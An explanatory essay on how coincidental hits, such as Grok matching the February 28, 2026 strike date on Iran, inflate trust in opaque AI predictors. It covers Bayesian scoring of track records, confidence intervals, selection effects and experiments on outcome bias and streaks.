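# How coincidental outcomes inflate trust in opaque AI predictions

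## What goes wrong when a lucky prediction earns trust

People who act on artificial intelligence (AI) predictions about patients, borrowers, prices and wars often cannot check how a system reached them. They can see only the prediction and, later, the outcome. A record of outcomes is evidence, but people tend to infer more from it than it supports. They credit lucky hits to skill, reinterpret vague predictions to fit what happened, and forget the misses or never write them down. These errors make a predictor look better than it is, and all three appear in an episode from February 2026.

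### Four chatbots and a date

On February 25, 2026, The Jerusalem Post published what it called a methodological exercise. American forces were massing in the Middle East, and US-Iranian nuclear talks were due in Geneva the next day. The newspaper had told four chatbots to consider all factors and say "exactly what day the US will attack Iran". It then pressed each for a narrower answer and asked some of them again in slower "deep research" modes or, in Grok's case, a newer test version.

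| Chatbot | First answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | No date | Early to mid-March as the riskiest period, then March 7 or 8 |
| Gemini (Google) | No date, but a sequence of diplomatic triggers | Between the evening of March 4 and the evening of March 6 |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | March 1, with a danger window through March 6 | March 3 |
| Grok (xAI) | February 28, a limited US strike that depended on the Geneva talks | February 28 again, if the talks brought no meaningful breakthrough |

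Much of the predictions' specificity came from the prompting. Claude first replied that any specific date would be made up, since even the decision-makers did not yet know. It later gave odds of 40 to 45 percent for a limited strike followed by a pause, and after one more prompt it named a particular weekend. In a later run, Gemini added that the attack would "almost certainly" begin at night. Before anyone knew the outcome, the newspaper concluded that the answers became more specific the harder it pushed, although the situation itself had become no clearer.

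Israel and the United States attacked Iran on Saturday, February 28, and the claim that Grok had predicted the date spread online within minutes. Al Bawaba's *Which AI app was able to predict exact date of Israel-US attack* (2026) said Grok had "accurately predicted" the timing of the war, as did the headline of Çıtak (2026), *xAI's Grok accurately predicts Feb 28 US-Israel strikes on Iran*. Elon Musk, whose company develops Grok, joined in. Republic World's *Did AI Really Predict the Date of a US–Israel Strike on Iran?* (2026) described many users hailing a breakthrough in predictive AI, and a widely shared reply that Grok had merely processed many signals and landed on a date that matched.

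The Jerusalem Post sided with the skeptics in its follow-up, writing that "it guessed, and the guess matched." In the paper's view, the match did not validate the model's reasoning, because a tense news cycle leaves few plausible time windows and one answer happened to fall on the right day. The paper attributed the story's rapid spread partly to Grok's close link to X, the Musk-owned platform where people already share breaking news and screenshots.

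### The three errors in the Grok story

A *chance hit* is a correct prediction that a predictor without skill would also have had an appreciable chance of making. Prices on Polymarket, a site where traders bet on events, give a rough idea of how hard it was to guess the date of a US strike on Iran. bne IntelliNews' *Polymarket traders put chance of US strike on Iran in 24 hours* (2026) reported on February 23 that the prices implied a 9 percent chance of a strike by February 26 and 13 percent by February 27, a difference of four percentage points for one extra day. If February 28 added about as much, a person who named that date in advance would have had roughly a 1 in 25 chance of being right.

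Considered alone, Grok's match was fairly surprising, but nobody had singled out Grok beforehand. The dates and windows that the four chatbots eventually produced covered every day from February 28 to March 8 except March 2, which fell inside ChatGPT's danger window. A strike on any of those days would have let someone claim that an AI had predicted it, crediting whichever chatbot's answer matched.

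The exact day also depended a good deal on chance. According to Axios' *U.S. and Israel delayed original Iran strike by a week, officials say* (2026), military planners had been preparing to strike on February 21. Officials named bad weather as one reason for the delay, though they disagreed about how much it mattered, and one pointed instead to the need for better coordination between the two militaries. A chatbot that answered "February 21" would have matched the original plan but been judged wrong. An Israeli defense official gave a somewhat different account in Reuters' *Israel's operation against Iran was coordinated with US, Israeli official says* (2026), saying that planners had settled the launch date weeks earlier. The date did not follow from the public information available to Grok under either account.

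Readers make a separate error when they reinterpret a prediction to fit the outcome. Grok's answer described a *limited US* strike, on condition that the Geneva talks failed. The actual operation was a joint one, and Axios reports that its opening strike targeted Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and gatherings of senior officials. Few people would have called that limited in advance. It is also unclear whether the talks failed. AFP's *Iran agreed not to stockpile enriched uranium, Oman mediator says* (2026) reported that Oman's foreign minister, who had mediated the talks, announced a "very important breakthrough" on February 27, but US officials told Axios that Iran had rejected their final offer and that the negotiations had achieved nothing. A reader who wants to score Grok's answer as correct can accept the American account and overlook the word "limited". If no strike had come, the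 same reader could have accepted the Omani account and excused Grok because the talks had succeeded. Al Bawaba presented the answer to its readers as a prediction of the timing of "the US-Israeli war on Iran".

News coverage reported the wrong predictions less accurately than the correct one. Al Bawaba said the systems had focused on March 5 to 15, a range that none of the published answers gives. ChatGPT's first answer, March 1, was only a day off, but the summary under Çıtak's headline lists only its later and less accurate answer, March 3. These misses are on record because the newspaper printed all four sets of answers before the event. Other people could have asked Grok the same question that month, and a user who got February 20 as an answer had little reason to post a screenshot of it on March 1. The public record holds one outcome and two identical answers, so without a count of the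 answers that nobody posted, there is no way to tell how often Grok was right about Iran.

### Terms for the overseer's problem

Suppose a program on a hospital ward reads patients' charts and produces a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An *opaque predictor* is a system whose users can see its predictions but cannot check how it reaches them. The program is one if nobody on the ward can trace how a chart becomes a score. The *overseer* is the person who decides whether to accept, question or override the predictions. Here, that is the nurse who sees a high score and chooses whether to call a doctor.

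*Trust* means how accurate the overseer believes the predictor to be, and *reliance* means how often the overseer acts on its output, whatever they say they believe. The two can differ. A nurse may think that nine in ten alerts are right and still call the doctor for only half of them, or doubt the program and follow it anyway at the end of a long shift. The *base rate* is how often the predicted event happens in a given population or period. If 3 in 100 patients on the ward develop sepsis, the base rate is 3 percent, and a program that never raised an alarm would be right about 97 patients in every 100. The base rate for a US attack on Iran is hard to state because there are so few comparable cases, but it was not zero. PolitiFact notes that American forces had already struck Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025.

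Two biases can affect people's judgment once they know an outcome. *Outcome bias* is giving the outcome more weight than it deserves as evidence of the quality of a decision or piece of advice. For example, two nurses might respond in the same way to identical scores for identical patients, but colleagues praise only the nurse whose patient recovers. *Hindsight bias* is overestimating how predictable an outcome was, or how clearly someone predicted it, after learning what happened. For example, after a patient collapses, a colleague might remember a score of 40 percent as an unmistakable warning.

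*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) is the classic demonstration of outcome bias. Twenty students read short descriptions of medical decisions, including all the relevant probabilities, and rated the thinking behind each one from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that relieves pain and adds five years to life expectancy but kills 8 percent of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, they rated decisions 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. Participants who were asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings, but outcomes affected them anyway. Twenty students is a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment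 with 692 people online and again found an effect.

Baron and Hershey cite a 1975 study of hindsight bias by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. Fischhoff told participants how a scenario had ended and asked what probability people who did not know the ending would have given it. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities such people actually gave. It is easy to make the same mistake with the Grok case. February 28 looks like an obvious choice now because it fell two days after the last round of talks, but on February 25 the public evidence also included a senior US official's statement that American forces would not all be in place until mid-March.

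Outcome bias makes a lucky answer look well reasoned, while hindsight bias makes a hedged answer look clear. Psychologists have disagreed about whether one bias works partly through the other. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch tested this in *Looking back on the London Olympics* and reported that the two have independent effects. If they are right, an overseer who has guarded against one bias must still guard against the other.

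### Why opacity leaves the overseer dependent on results

Baron and Hershey thought that whether it is legitimate to judge a decision by its outcome depends on how much the decision-maker knows that the judge does not. In their experiments, the judge had every relevant fact the physician had, so the patient's death could add no information about the quality of the decision. When the decision-maker has a lot of hidden information, the outcome is a clue to it, and judging by results is reasonable, though fallible, because there is little else to go on. They thought this was especially true when decision-makers have a motive to deceive the people evaluating them.

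An opaque predictor puts the overseer in that second position almost by definition. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, examined the human version of the problem, which is how a layperson can tell which experts to trust. A patient choosing between two surgeons can at least ask where they trained or listen to each respond to the other. Chatbots also give reasons, as Grok did, and the overseer can check whether the facts in them are true. The newspaper found that Reuters' reporting supported the timeline Grok cited. But the overseer can't check whether those facts produced the date. The reasons also don't help much in choosing between systems, since ChatGPT's answers relied on the same kind of public markers as Grok's and gave March 1 and then March 3.

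Learning from outcomes is rational, and an overseer of an opaque predictor has almost nothing else to learn from. Baron and Hershey illustrate this kind of learning with a deck of cards. Someone who doesn't know what share of the deck is red learns something from each card drawn, while someone drawing from an ordinary deck and replacing each card learns nothing, because the share is already known. An opaque predictor resembles the unknown deck, so a hit should raise the overseer's opinion of it a little. How much depends on how much more probable the hit was from a skilled predictor than from an unskilled one. The mistake in the Grok story was to treat one hit as though it had revealed how skilled the predictor was.

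Some philosophers defend hindsight itself. In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, Hedden discusses a juror who must estimate how probable a derailment was on the evidence available beforehand, and who gives a higher estimate after learning that a train did derail. Hedden argues that this is usually permissible, because nobody is certain of having weighed the earlier evidence correctly and the derailment suggests that any error was an underestimate. The LessWrong essay *Only fools avoid hindsight bias* makes a similar case. A commenter there objected that anyone who rates a forecaster by such revised probabilities will systematically overrate the forecaster's accuracy. Both can be right: the overseer may conclude that a strike was more foreseeable than it had seemed, but must still grade Grok on the answer it gave on February 25.

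The opposite error is to drop a good predictor after one visible mistake. In Baron and Hershey's study, the same operation that earned the physician a rating of 0.85 earned −0.05 when the patient died, although their evidence concerns doctors' decisions and not software. They also remark that nobody usually sets up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well, so lucky successes escape the scrutiny that failures attract. Yet even a predictor that is right nine times in ten will make at least one mistake in ten independent predictions about 65 percent of the time, and an overseer who abandons it then may go back to something worse.

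To evaluate a predictor soundly, an overseer first works out how much a run of correct predictions could show, and allows for how streaks sway the person judging. The overseer then writes down each prediction before the outcome, counts the misses as well as the hits, compares the whole record with a simple baseline, and checks whether the predictions themselves changed what happened. Finally, the overseer tests whether the people in charge catch wrong advice, then decides how far to rely on the predictor and what would be reason to reconsider.

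## Calculating how much a run of correct predictions shows

Suppose an opaque predictor makes five yes-or-no predictions and gets all five right. If both outcomes were equally likely each time, someone flipping a coin would do as well once in 32 attempts on average. To judge whether the predictor was lucky, an overseer needs to know what share of perfect records come from coin-flippers. That share also depends on how rare skilled predictors are, so the chance that the predictor was lucky may be higher or lower than 1 in 32.

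### Bayes' rule for a track record

Bayes' rule is the theorem for revising a probability in light of new evidence. It is simplest to use with odds: a 1 percent chance that a predictor is skilled means odds of 1 to 99. University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* sets out the odds form, which for a track record becomes:

*odds of skill after the record = likelihood ratio × odds of skill before the record*

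The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a record of predictions is if the predictor has a stated skill than if it has none. If a skilled predictor is right 80 percent of the time and an unskilled one 50 percent, each hit multiplies the odds of skill by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each miss by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If the chance of skill is 1 percent before any results are in, five straight hits multiply the odds by about 10.5 and raise the chance to about 10 percent. Ten straight hits multiply the odds by about 110 and raise the chance to about 53 percent.

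Counting predictors gives the same result. If 10 of 1,000 predictors are skilled and the other 990 are guessing, then on average about 3 of the skilled ones and 31 of the guessers will get their first five predictions right. Only about 3 of the 34 perfect records therefore belong to skilled predictors.

A single miss cancels the evidence from almost two hits. Nine hits out of ten leave the chance of skill at about 22 percent, and eight out of ten leave it at 6.5 percent. A predictor with 80 percent accuracy should average eight out of ten, so ten predictions will usually leave the overseer doubtful even when the skill is real. A longer record with the same success rate is stronger evidence, and 28 hits in 35 predictions raise the chance of skill to about 90 percent.

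The answer depends heavily on the two assumed figures:

| Prior chance of skill | Accuracy if skilled | Chance of skill after 5 straight hits | After 10 straight hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 53% |
| 1% | 90% | 16% | 78% |
| 10% | 80% | 54% | 92% |
| 50% | 80% | 91% | 99% |

Each correct prediction can at most double the odds that a predictor is skilled, even if we assume a skilled predictor is never wrong, because a coin-flipper is right half the time. Five correct predictions in a row can therefore raise a 1 percent prior probability of skill to no more than about 24 percent.

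Nobody can look up the prior. The record of comparable systems may suggest a figure, but often it will be a guess. The overseer can still work backwards from a person's final confidence. Anyone who is 90 percent sure of a predictor's skill after five straight hits must have started at about 46 percent, and the overseer can ask them why.

The factor of 1.6 also applies only if an unskilled predictor is right half the time. For an event as rare as sepsis on the hospital ward, a predictor that always answers "no" is right far more often, so a correct "no sepsis" is very weak evidence of skill.

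Multiplying the factors together is valid only if the results are independent, meaning that for a predictor of known skill, one result gives no information about the next. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that, in September 2024, forecasts political and economic events for the following year. Many of those events depend on who wins the US presidential election. A reckless forecaster that assumes one winner, instead of allowing for both results, will do well on many questions at once if the guess is right. If five predictions all depend entirely on the election, getting all five right is only as much evidence of skill as getting one right, and the chance of skill rises from 1 percent to 1.6 percent instead of 10. The paper suggests testing over several separate periods, each with a new starting date, so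 that no single event determines all the results.

### What a short record leaves open

The worked example allows only two kinds of predictor, but true accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. A *95 percent confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 percent of repeated samples. For nine correct predictions out of ten, the standard exact method gives a range from about 56 percent to nearly 100 percent. A predictor at the bottom of that range would get nine or more right only 2.5 percent of the time, and one at the top would get nine or fewer right 2.5 percent of the time. The record is therefore consistent with both a predictor slightly better than a coin flip and one that is almost always right. For five out of five, the range starts at 48 percent, so it includes the 50 percent accuracy of a coin flip.

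The formula that many AI evaluations use is misleading here because it relies on an approximation that works for large samples. For nine correct predictions out of ten, it gives a range of 71 to 109 percent. For ten out of ten, it gives a range of zero width, which would mean there was no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated results with known true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, its 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. They consider the exact method too cautious and prefer either the Wilson interval, another formula, or a Bayesian interval. The choice makes little difference to an overseer with ten results, since both alternatives still give a wide range, about 60 to 98 percent for nine out of ten.

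For a record with no errors, a shortcut from drug safety research gives an upper limit on the error rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* describes this *rule of three*: if a harmful event never occurs in *n* patients, the upper 95 percent limit on its probability is about 3/*n*. The rule works because a predictor with an error rate of 3/*n* has roughly a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes in *n* trials. A predictor with no errors in 30 trials could therefore still have an error rate near 10 percent. The overseer would need about 300 trials without an error to lower the limit to 1 percent.

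These ranges are, if anything, too narrow for most real records. They assume that the trials were independent and that the overseer didn't keep checking the results and stop when they looked good. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual formula also fails when questions come in groups, such as several about the same passage of text.

### Picking the best of many predictors

If 32 people each call five coin flips, each has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (31/32)³², or about 64 percent. With 100 people it is about 96 percent. Someone who sees only a perfect record cannot tell from it whether one person was tested or 100.

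The winner can still deserve as much credit as a predictor that earned the same record alone. If the 32 are unrelated and each started with a 1 percent chance of being skilled, the winner's chance of being skilled is still about 10 percent. The low prior already accounts for the lucky guessers, as it did among the 1,000 predictors. Ignoring the prior because the record looks so unlikely is a mistake, and so is raising it because this predictor won.

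Hidden attempts by a single developer weaken the evidence far more. Suppose a company runs 32 equally accurate versions of its predictor and shows customers one that got five out of five. If each version is right 80 percent of the time, at least one is almost certain to get a perfect score. If each is right only half the time, the chance is still 64 percent. The likelihood ratio therefore drops from 10.5 to about 1.6, and a customer who was 1 percent confident in the predictor beforehand should still be less than 2 percent confident. The same applies when a user asks one chatbot the same questions 32 times and posts only the best run.

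AI developers have been able to do something similar. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking that scores chatbots by comparing their answers in pairs. A few favored companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. In a simulation where scores averaged 1,200, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. The extra points came from picking the top result. A weaker family of models could overtake a stronger one that had entered only once.

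Finance has the most developed mathematics on this problem, because traders can test thousands of strategies on past prices in an afternoon. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014), Bailey, Borwein and colleagues generated about four years of random daily prices and searched 8,800 trading rules for the most profitable. A standard test put the chance that the winning rule was worthless below 1 percent, even though the prices contained no pattern, because the calculation didn't account for the other rules tried. Bailey and colleagues conclude that nobody can assess the risk of such a false discovery unless the researcher reports the number of attempts.

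They also describe a fraud that needs no forecasting. An investment manager e-mails a long list of people about next month's stock market, telling half that it will rise and half that it will fall. After a month, the manager drops everyone who got the wrong prediction and splits the rest in the same way. If the list starts with 10,240 people, 10 are left after ten months. Each of them has seen ten correct predictions in a row and doesn't know about the 10,230 people who were dropped.

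In practice, the procedure produces runs of correct predictions about as often as calculated. *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?* (Powdthavee and Riyanto, 2014) used a version of it to give students sealed predictions of coin flips in a laboratory. Of 378 participants, 191 saw a correct first prediction, 92 saw two in a row, 48 saw three and 23 saw four. Real frauds of this kind may be rare. According to Breaking Nasdaq's *The Baltimore Stockbroker Parable*, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg knows of no real case, though the illusionist Derren Brown staged a version with horse races for television.

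For any one recipient, the scheme produces ten hits exactly as often as a coin-flipper would, 1 time in 1,024, so the recipient can't tell the two apart from the run alone. The recipient should worry about the prior, which is how many people who send unsolicited stock tips are honest and skilled. A journalist who later interviews one of the ten investors who saw ten hits learns even less, because the scheme was certain to produce them. Bailey and colleagues advise investors to demand a run so long that faking it would cost more than it earned. With e-mail, the run would have to be very long, because a list of about a million addresses is enough to show one person 20 straight hits.

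### Counting the dates in the Iran episode

In the Iran exercise, different chatbots gave different dates and the public noticed the one that matched, as in a stock-tip scheme, though nobody designed it that way. The Jerusalem Post published the answers on February 25, and the last date in them was March 8. Together they covered eight of the eleven days from February 26 to March 8, all but February 26, February 27 and March 2.

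The count depends slightly on the rules. Including ChatGPT's wider danger window would add March 2 and bring the count to nine. Gemini's window ran from one evening to another, so under a strict reading a strike on the morning of March 4 would not match. Ending the period on the last date named also makes the coverage look as complete as possible. A strike in mid-March would have matched only Claude's vaguer early answer. The dates cluster because the systems were working from much the same news. ChatGPT cited President Trump's public deadline of 10 to 15 days from February 19, which ran out between March 1 and March 6.

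If a strike was coming within those eleven days and each day was equally likely, there was a 73 percent chance that at least one chatbot would name the right day. The chance is lower if there might have been no strike. The betting prices that bne IntelliNews reported implied a chance of roughly 4 percent for a single day, which gives about a third for the eight days the chatbots named. That is still about eight times the chance that a single date picked in advance would match.

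### When a precise hit is stronger evidence

Grok correctly naming the exact day of an attack should in principle count for more than calling a coin flip, because it is much harder to do by chance. A correct call on a coin flip can at most double the odds that a predictor has skill. A guesser has only about a 4 percent chance of naming the right day, so a correct date could multiply those odds by as much as 25.

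It would do so only if a skilled predictor were certain to name the day. If a skilled predictor would name it 40 percent of the time, the factor is 10, about the same as for five yes-or-no hits. At 8 percent, the factor is only 2. The lower figure is easy to believe here, since the planned date had already slipped by a week for reasons the public could not have foreseen. The 4 percent chance for a predictor without skill may also be too low. Gambling and the Law's *Did insiders bet on war with Iran* reports that bets on February 28 sold for as little as ten cents on the dollar in the final hours. If that chance were 10 percent, the factor could not exceed 10.

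Selection reduces this factor further, because there was about a one-in-three chance that at least one chatbot would match by luck. A match by any one of them could therefore at most triple the odds of skill, even if skilled chatbots were certain to produce at least one match. Someone who had singled out Grok beforehand could use the larger factor, but the other three answers would still matter if the four systems have similar abilities. If each answer counts as one try, with a 40 percent chance of success for a skilled chatbot and 4 percent for an unskilled one, one hit and three misses multiply the odds by about 2.4.

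A correct bold prediction can even be evidence against skill. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, derived this result from a formal model and found it consistent with two laboratory experiments and with professional forecasts in the Wall Street Journal. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, one of the few forecasters who correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. In the two preceding periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

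A correct extreme prediction can be evidence that the forecaster is a poor one. Suppose that in 100 attempts each, a poor forecaster makes 30 extreme predictions and gets about 3 right, while a careful one makes 4 and gets about 2 right. The careful forecaster's extreme predictions are far more reliable, but the poor forecaster makes more correct ones. An observer who learns only that one of them has just made a correct extreme prediction should lean slightly toward thinking it was the poor forecaster, because the likelihood ratio is about 3 to 2.

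Evaluating forecasters only after a catastrophe also rewards those who always predict one. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and another added a large constant to each of those forecasts. Over all the outcomes, the exaggerated forecasts had an average error of 2.51, against 0.64 for the originals. But when Lerch and colleagues scored only the highest 5 percent of outcomes, the exaggerated forecasts had the lower average error, 1.16 against 1.35.

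*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) proposes grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened. For Grok, that would mean collecting every case in which it named a date for a military strike, including the dates that passed without one, and calculating how often it was right.

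## How streaks and lucky results change people's trust

Few people apply Bayes' rule when they judge a predictor by its results. Economists and psychologists have run experiments to measure how much a lucky streak sways them.

People make two opposite mistakes about streaks. The *gambler's fallacy* is expecting a streak of independent events to reverse, as when a roulette player bets on red because black has come up five times. The *hot-hand fallacy* is expecting a streak to continue when the chance of success has not changed. The name comes from basketball, where fans believe a player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again. After a predictor makes five correct predictions in a row, an overseer who commits the gambler's fallacy thinks it is due for a miss, while one who commits the hot-hand fallacy trusts the sixth prediction too much.

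### Paying for predictions of coin flips

Powdthavee and Riyanto chose fair coin flips because nobody can predict them with skill. The students in their experiment supplied the coins, took turns flipping them and bet on five flips. Each student also had five sealed envelopes, each containing a prediction for one flip. Students started with 100 tokens in Thailand and 300 in Singapore, and opening an envelope before the flip cost 10. Opening it afterwards was free, so students could track the predictions' accuracy without paying. The experimenters did not say who had made the predictions or how.

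Of the 378 students, 55 bought the first prediction, before they had seen any results. Powdthavee and Riyanto analyzed them separately, since some may have believed from the start that coins are predictable. Among the other 323, about 9 percent bought the next prediction after seeing one correct one. The share rose to 17 percent after two correct predictions, 31 percent after three and 43 percent after four. Only 1 to 4 percent of students bought after seeing a mix of correct and incorrect predictions. Most buyers then bet in line with the prediction, and in two of the last three rounds they staked significantly more than the other students. Students who scored better on a test of probability were not detectably less susceptible to streaks.

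The 43 percent comes from 10 buyers in a group of 22 or 23, so the true share could plausibly be from about a quarter to two-thirds. The steady rise over four rounds is better evidence than the last figure. However, the groups overlap, because everyone with four correct predictions had earlier been in the group with three.

After two heads in a row, the students were about 31 percentage points less likely to bet on heads. They expected the coin to reverse, but some of them, watching the same flips, expected the predictions in the envelopes to keep being right.

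A slight suspicion of a trick could justify some of the late purchases, but not the early ones. The students knew that the coin was fair but not where the predictions came from, so a student might have suspected the experimenters of a trick. Suppose a student gave a 1 percent chance to a trick that made every prediction correct. Four correct predictions multiply the odds by 16 and raise that chance to about 14 percent. Because a winning bet pays double, seeing the next prediction is then worth 14 percent of the stake on average, and paying 10 tokens makes sense for anyone who stakes more than about 72. After only one correct prediction, the chance is 2 percent, and the stake would have to exceed 500 tokens, which is more than any student started with.

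Powdthavee and Riyanto also list reasons someone might buy a prediction without believing it, such as avoiding regret or having something to blame for a lost bet. But the students in Singapore who bought after four correct predictions mostly cited that record, with answers such as "The past predictions were correct."

### Explaining how the predictions came about

Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024), in *When Transparency Fails*, repeated the experiment with 750 students in Singapore. Before the first bet, about half of the students saw a tree diagram showing how the experimenters had divided the predictions between heads and tails, as in the stock-tip scheme, so that some students were bound to see a run of correct predictions. The researchers also varied who received the students' 10 points, which went to the experimenters for about half of the students and to the charity CARE International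 for the others.

The table shows how many students bought or donated for the next prediction after an unbroken run of correct ones, including those who had also done so in the first round.

| Correct predictions so far | Payment, no explanation | Payment, explanation | Donation, no explanation | Donation, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 of 94 (16%) | 10 of 99 (10%) | 23 of 80 (29%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
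| 2 | 10 of 45 (22%) | 11 of 50 (22%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 12 of 43 (28%) |
| 3 | 6 of 22 (27%) | 3 of 25 (12%) | 13 of 19 (68%) | 6 of 19 (32%) |
| 4 | 4 of 11 (36%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 5 of 11 (45%) |

The explanation probably weakened belief in lucky streaks, but too few students had long streaks to show by how much. Powdthavee and colleagues conclude that it weakened the belief greatly. After three or four hits, the share of paying students who bought was about half as large with the explanation as without it. But the drop from 36 to 17 percent after four hits is a difference of two people, and after two hits the explanation made no difference. In the researchers' regression, the effect of a streak did not differ significantly between the two payment groups at any streak length.

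Asking for a donation raised demand again, even among students who had seen the diagram. The researchers suggest that people donated partly in the hope that a good deed would keep their luck going. They acknowledge that a correct run might simply have put students in a generous mood, but note that people who had paid or donated also tended to follow the prediction and place larger bets, which a good mood alone would not explain. The donation groups are just as small, so the 90 percent is not a reliable estimate, but the pattern suggests that an explanation may not curb demand when people have another reason to want the prediction.

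The students' diagram explained how the record of predictions arose by showing that other students had received the wrong predictions. It did not explain any reasoning behind the predictions, because there was none. A company can likewise explain an AI system's record without understanding how the system works, by disclosing how many versions it tested and how many users saw a different answer.

A recent fraud shows why such disclosure is needed. Powdthavee and colleagues describe a currency-trading version of the stock-tip fraud, in which a self-styled guru on Instagram sent opposite forecasts to different followers and then publicized only the correct ones.

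### Identical records from an AI, a person and dice

Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, tested whether people read a record differently when they think an AI produced it. They recruited 900 people online and, as planned, excluded the fastest and slowest 5 percent, which left 810. Every participant saw the same 24 records of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and decided after each record whether to count on the ninth outcome being a success. One group learned that the records showed an AI model's predictions of whether stocks would rise or fall. A second group learned that a person had made the predictions. A third learned that the outcomes were dice rolls, which counted as successes if they beat a fixed but unknown threshold.

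Every record had a mirror image with the successes and failures swapped, so six successes and two failures became two successes and six failures. Herold and colleagues measured how much more often each participant counted on success after the mostly successful records than after their mirror images. A score of 1 means the participant always counted on success after the mostly successful records and never after their mirror images, while 0 means no difference. The average score was 0.61 for records attributed to people, 0.56 for AI and 0.30 for dice.

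The gap between AI and people is small and uncertain. A rank test of participants' scores found no significant difference, but a regression on individual decisions did. According to the preregistration, *Belief reactions to sequential AI predictions* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025), the rank test could reliably detect a difference only if a random member of one group outscored a random member of the other at least 56.6 percent of the time, so it could easily have missed a smaller gap.

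Herold and colleagues also reversed some records, moving a run of at least four identical outcomes from the beginning to the end or vice versa. If people believe that predictors go through hot spells, they should count on success more often when the successes came last. The order barely changed the average score for AI and human records, and in the regression, confidence in the AI was even slightly lower after late successes. In the dice group, participants counted on success about 14 percentage points less often when the successes came last, which is the gambler's fallacy. The result was nearly the same for streaks of successes alone.

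Participants therefore took a good record as evidence that a predictor was accurate, but they did not take a recent streak as evidence that it was temporarily more accurate. An overseer is more likely to overestimate a predictor's lasting accuracy after a few correct predictions than to believe it is on a hot streak.

### When expecting more success is reasonable

Participants in Herold and colleagues' experiment did not know the success rate, even in the dice group, so they could learn from each outcome, like someone drawing from Baron and Hershey's unknown deck. Six successes in eight rolls suggest that the threshold is low. If each threshold from one to six was equally likely at the start, the chance that the next roll succeeds is about 70 percent after six successes in eight rolls and about 30 percent after two.

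A participant who reasoned this way would have counted on success after every mostly successful record and never after the same record with successes and failures swapped, for a score of 1. The dice group scored 0.30, so its members reacted too weakly to the record. In an exploratory analysis that fits this reading, dice participants with above-average scores on tests of numeracy and reasoning reacted to past success more like the AI and human groups did. Responding to the order of the rolls was a mistake, however, because a fixed threshold makes every roll equally informative.

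Whether the AI group reacted too strongly depends on how plausible skill was to begin with. The AI models had little room for skill, because they had to predict the next day's movement of a randomly chosen stock after seeing only whether it had risen or fallen on each of five days. If there was a 1 percent chance that the predictor was skilled enough to be right 80 percent of the time, and otherwise it was guessing, then six correct predictions out of eight raise the chance of skill to only about 2.6 percent.

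Even then, the next prediction would be slightly more likely to be right than wrong, so counting on it would still be the better answer. Someone who thinks the next success has a 51 percent chance would give the same yes-or-no answer as someone who thinks it has a 95 percent chance. The scores of 0.56 and 0.61 measure how often people chose the answer the record favored, not how confident they were, so they cannot establish that people overrated the AI.

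Other research supports the importance of the unknown success rate. Rao (2019) found that when the underlying rate was unclear, people updated their expectations from the outcomes regardless of what produced them. When people knew the rate was 50 percent, they raised their expectations cautiously for a person acting with a goal but expected reversals from a random device. *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events* (2023) uses six experiments to argue that such judgments depend on what people think is producing the outcomes and how sure they are of a particular base rate.

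Herold and colleagues' results don't quite fit Rao's first finding, because their participants reacted less to dice even though the rate was unknown. The word "dice" may have led some people to assume a rate of one half despite the instructions, but the experiment did not test this.

### One result and trust in a decision aid

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 people did a memory task with an automated decision aid. Participants first looked at 150 pictures. In each of 40 trials, they saw two pictures, chose the one they remembered, received the aid's recommendation and made a final choice. After each trial, they learned whether their final choice was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group, but participants knew only that it was imperfect.

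| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Yang and colleagues left out two other combinations because almost nobody responded in those ways. In one, a person had the right answer, received correct advice and then switched to the wrong answer.

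Participants showed outcome bias after wrong advice. When their first answer was right and the aid recommended a wrong one, their trust in the aid fell by 5.0 points if they followed the advice and by 3.7 points if they kept their own answer. The advice was equally wrong in both cases, but participants partly forgave an error that did no harm. An overseer who does the same will underestimate the seriousness of errors that someone happened to catch.

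The researchers also expected correct advice to raise trust more when the final answer was right. The experiment gives no good evidence of this, since the difference between 1.9 and 1.6 points could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that people who succeeded by taking the aid's advice were reluctant to give it full credit.

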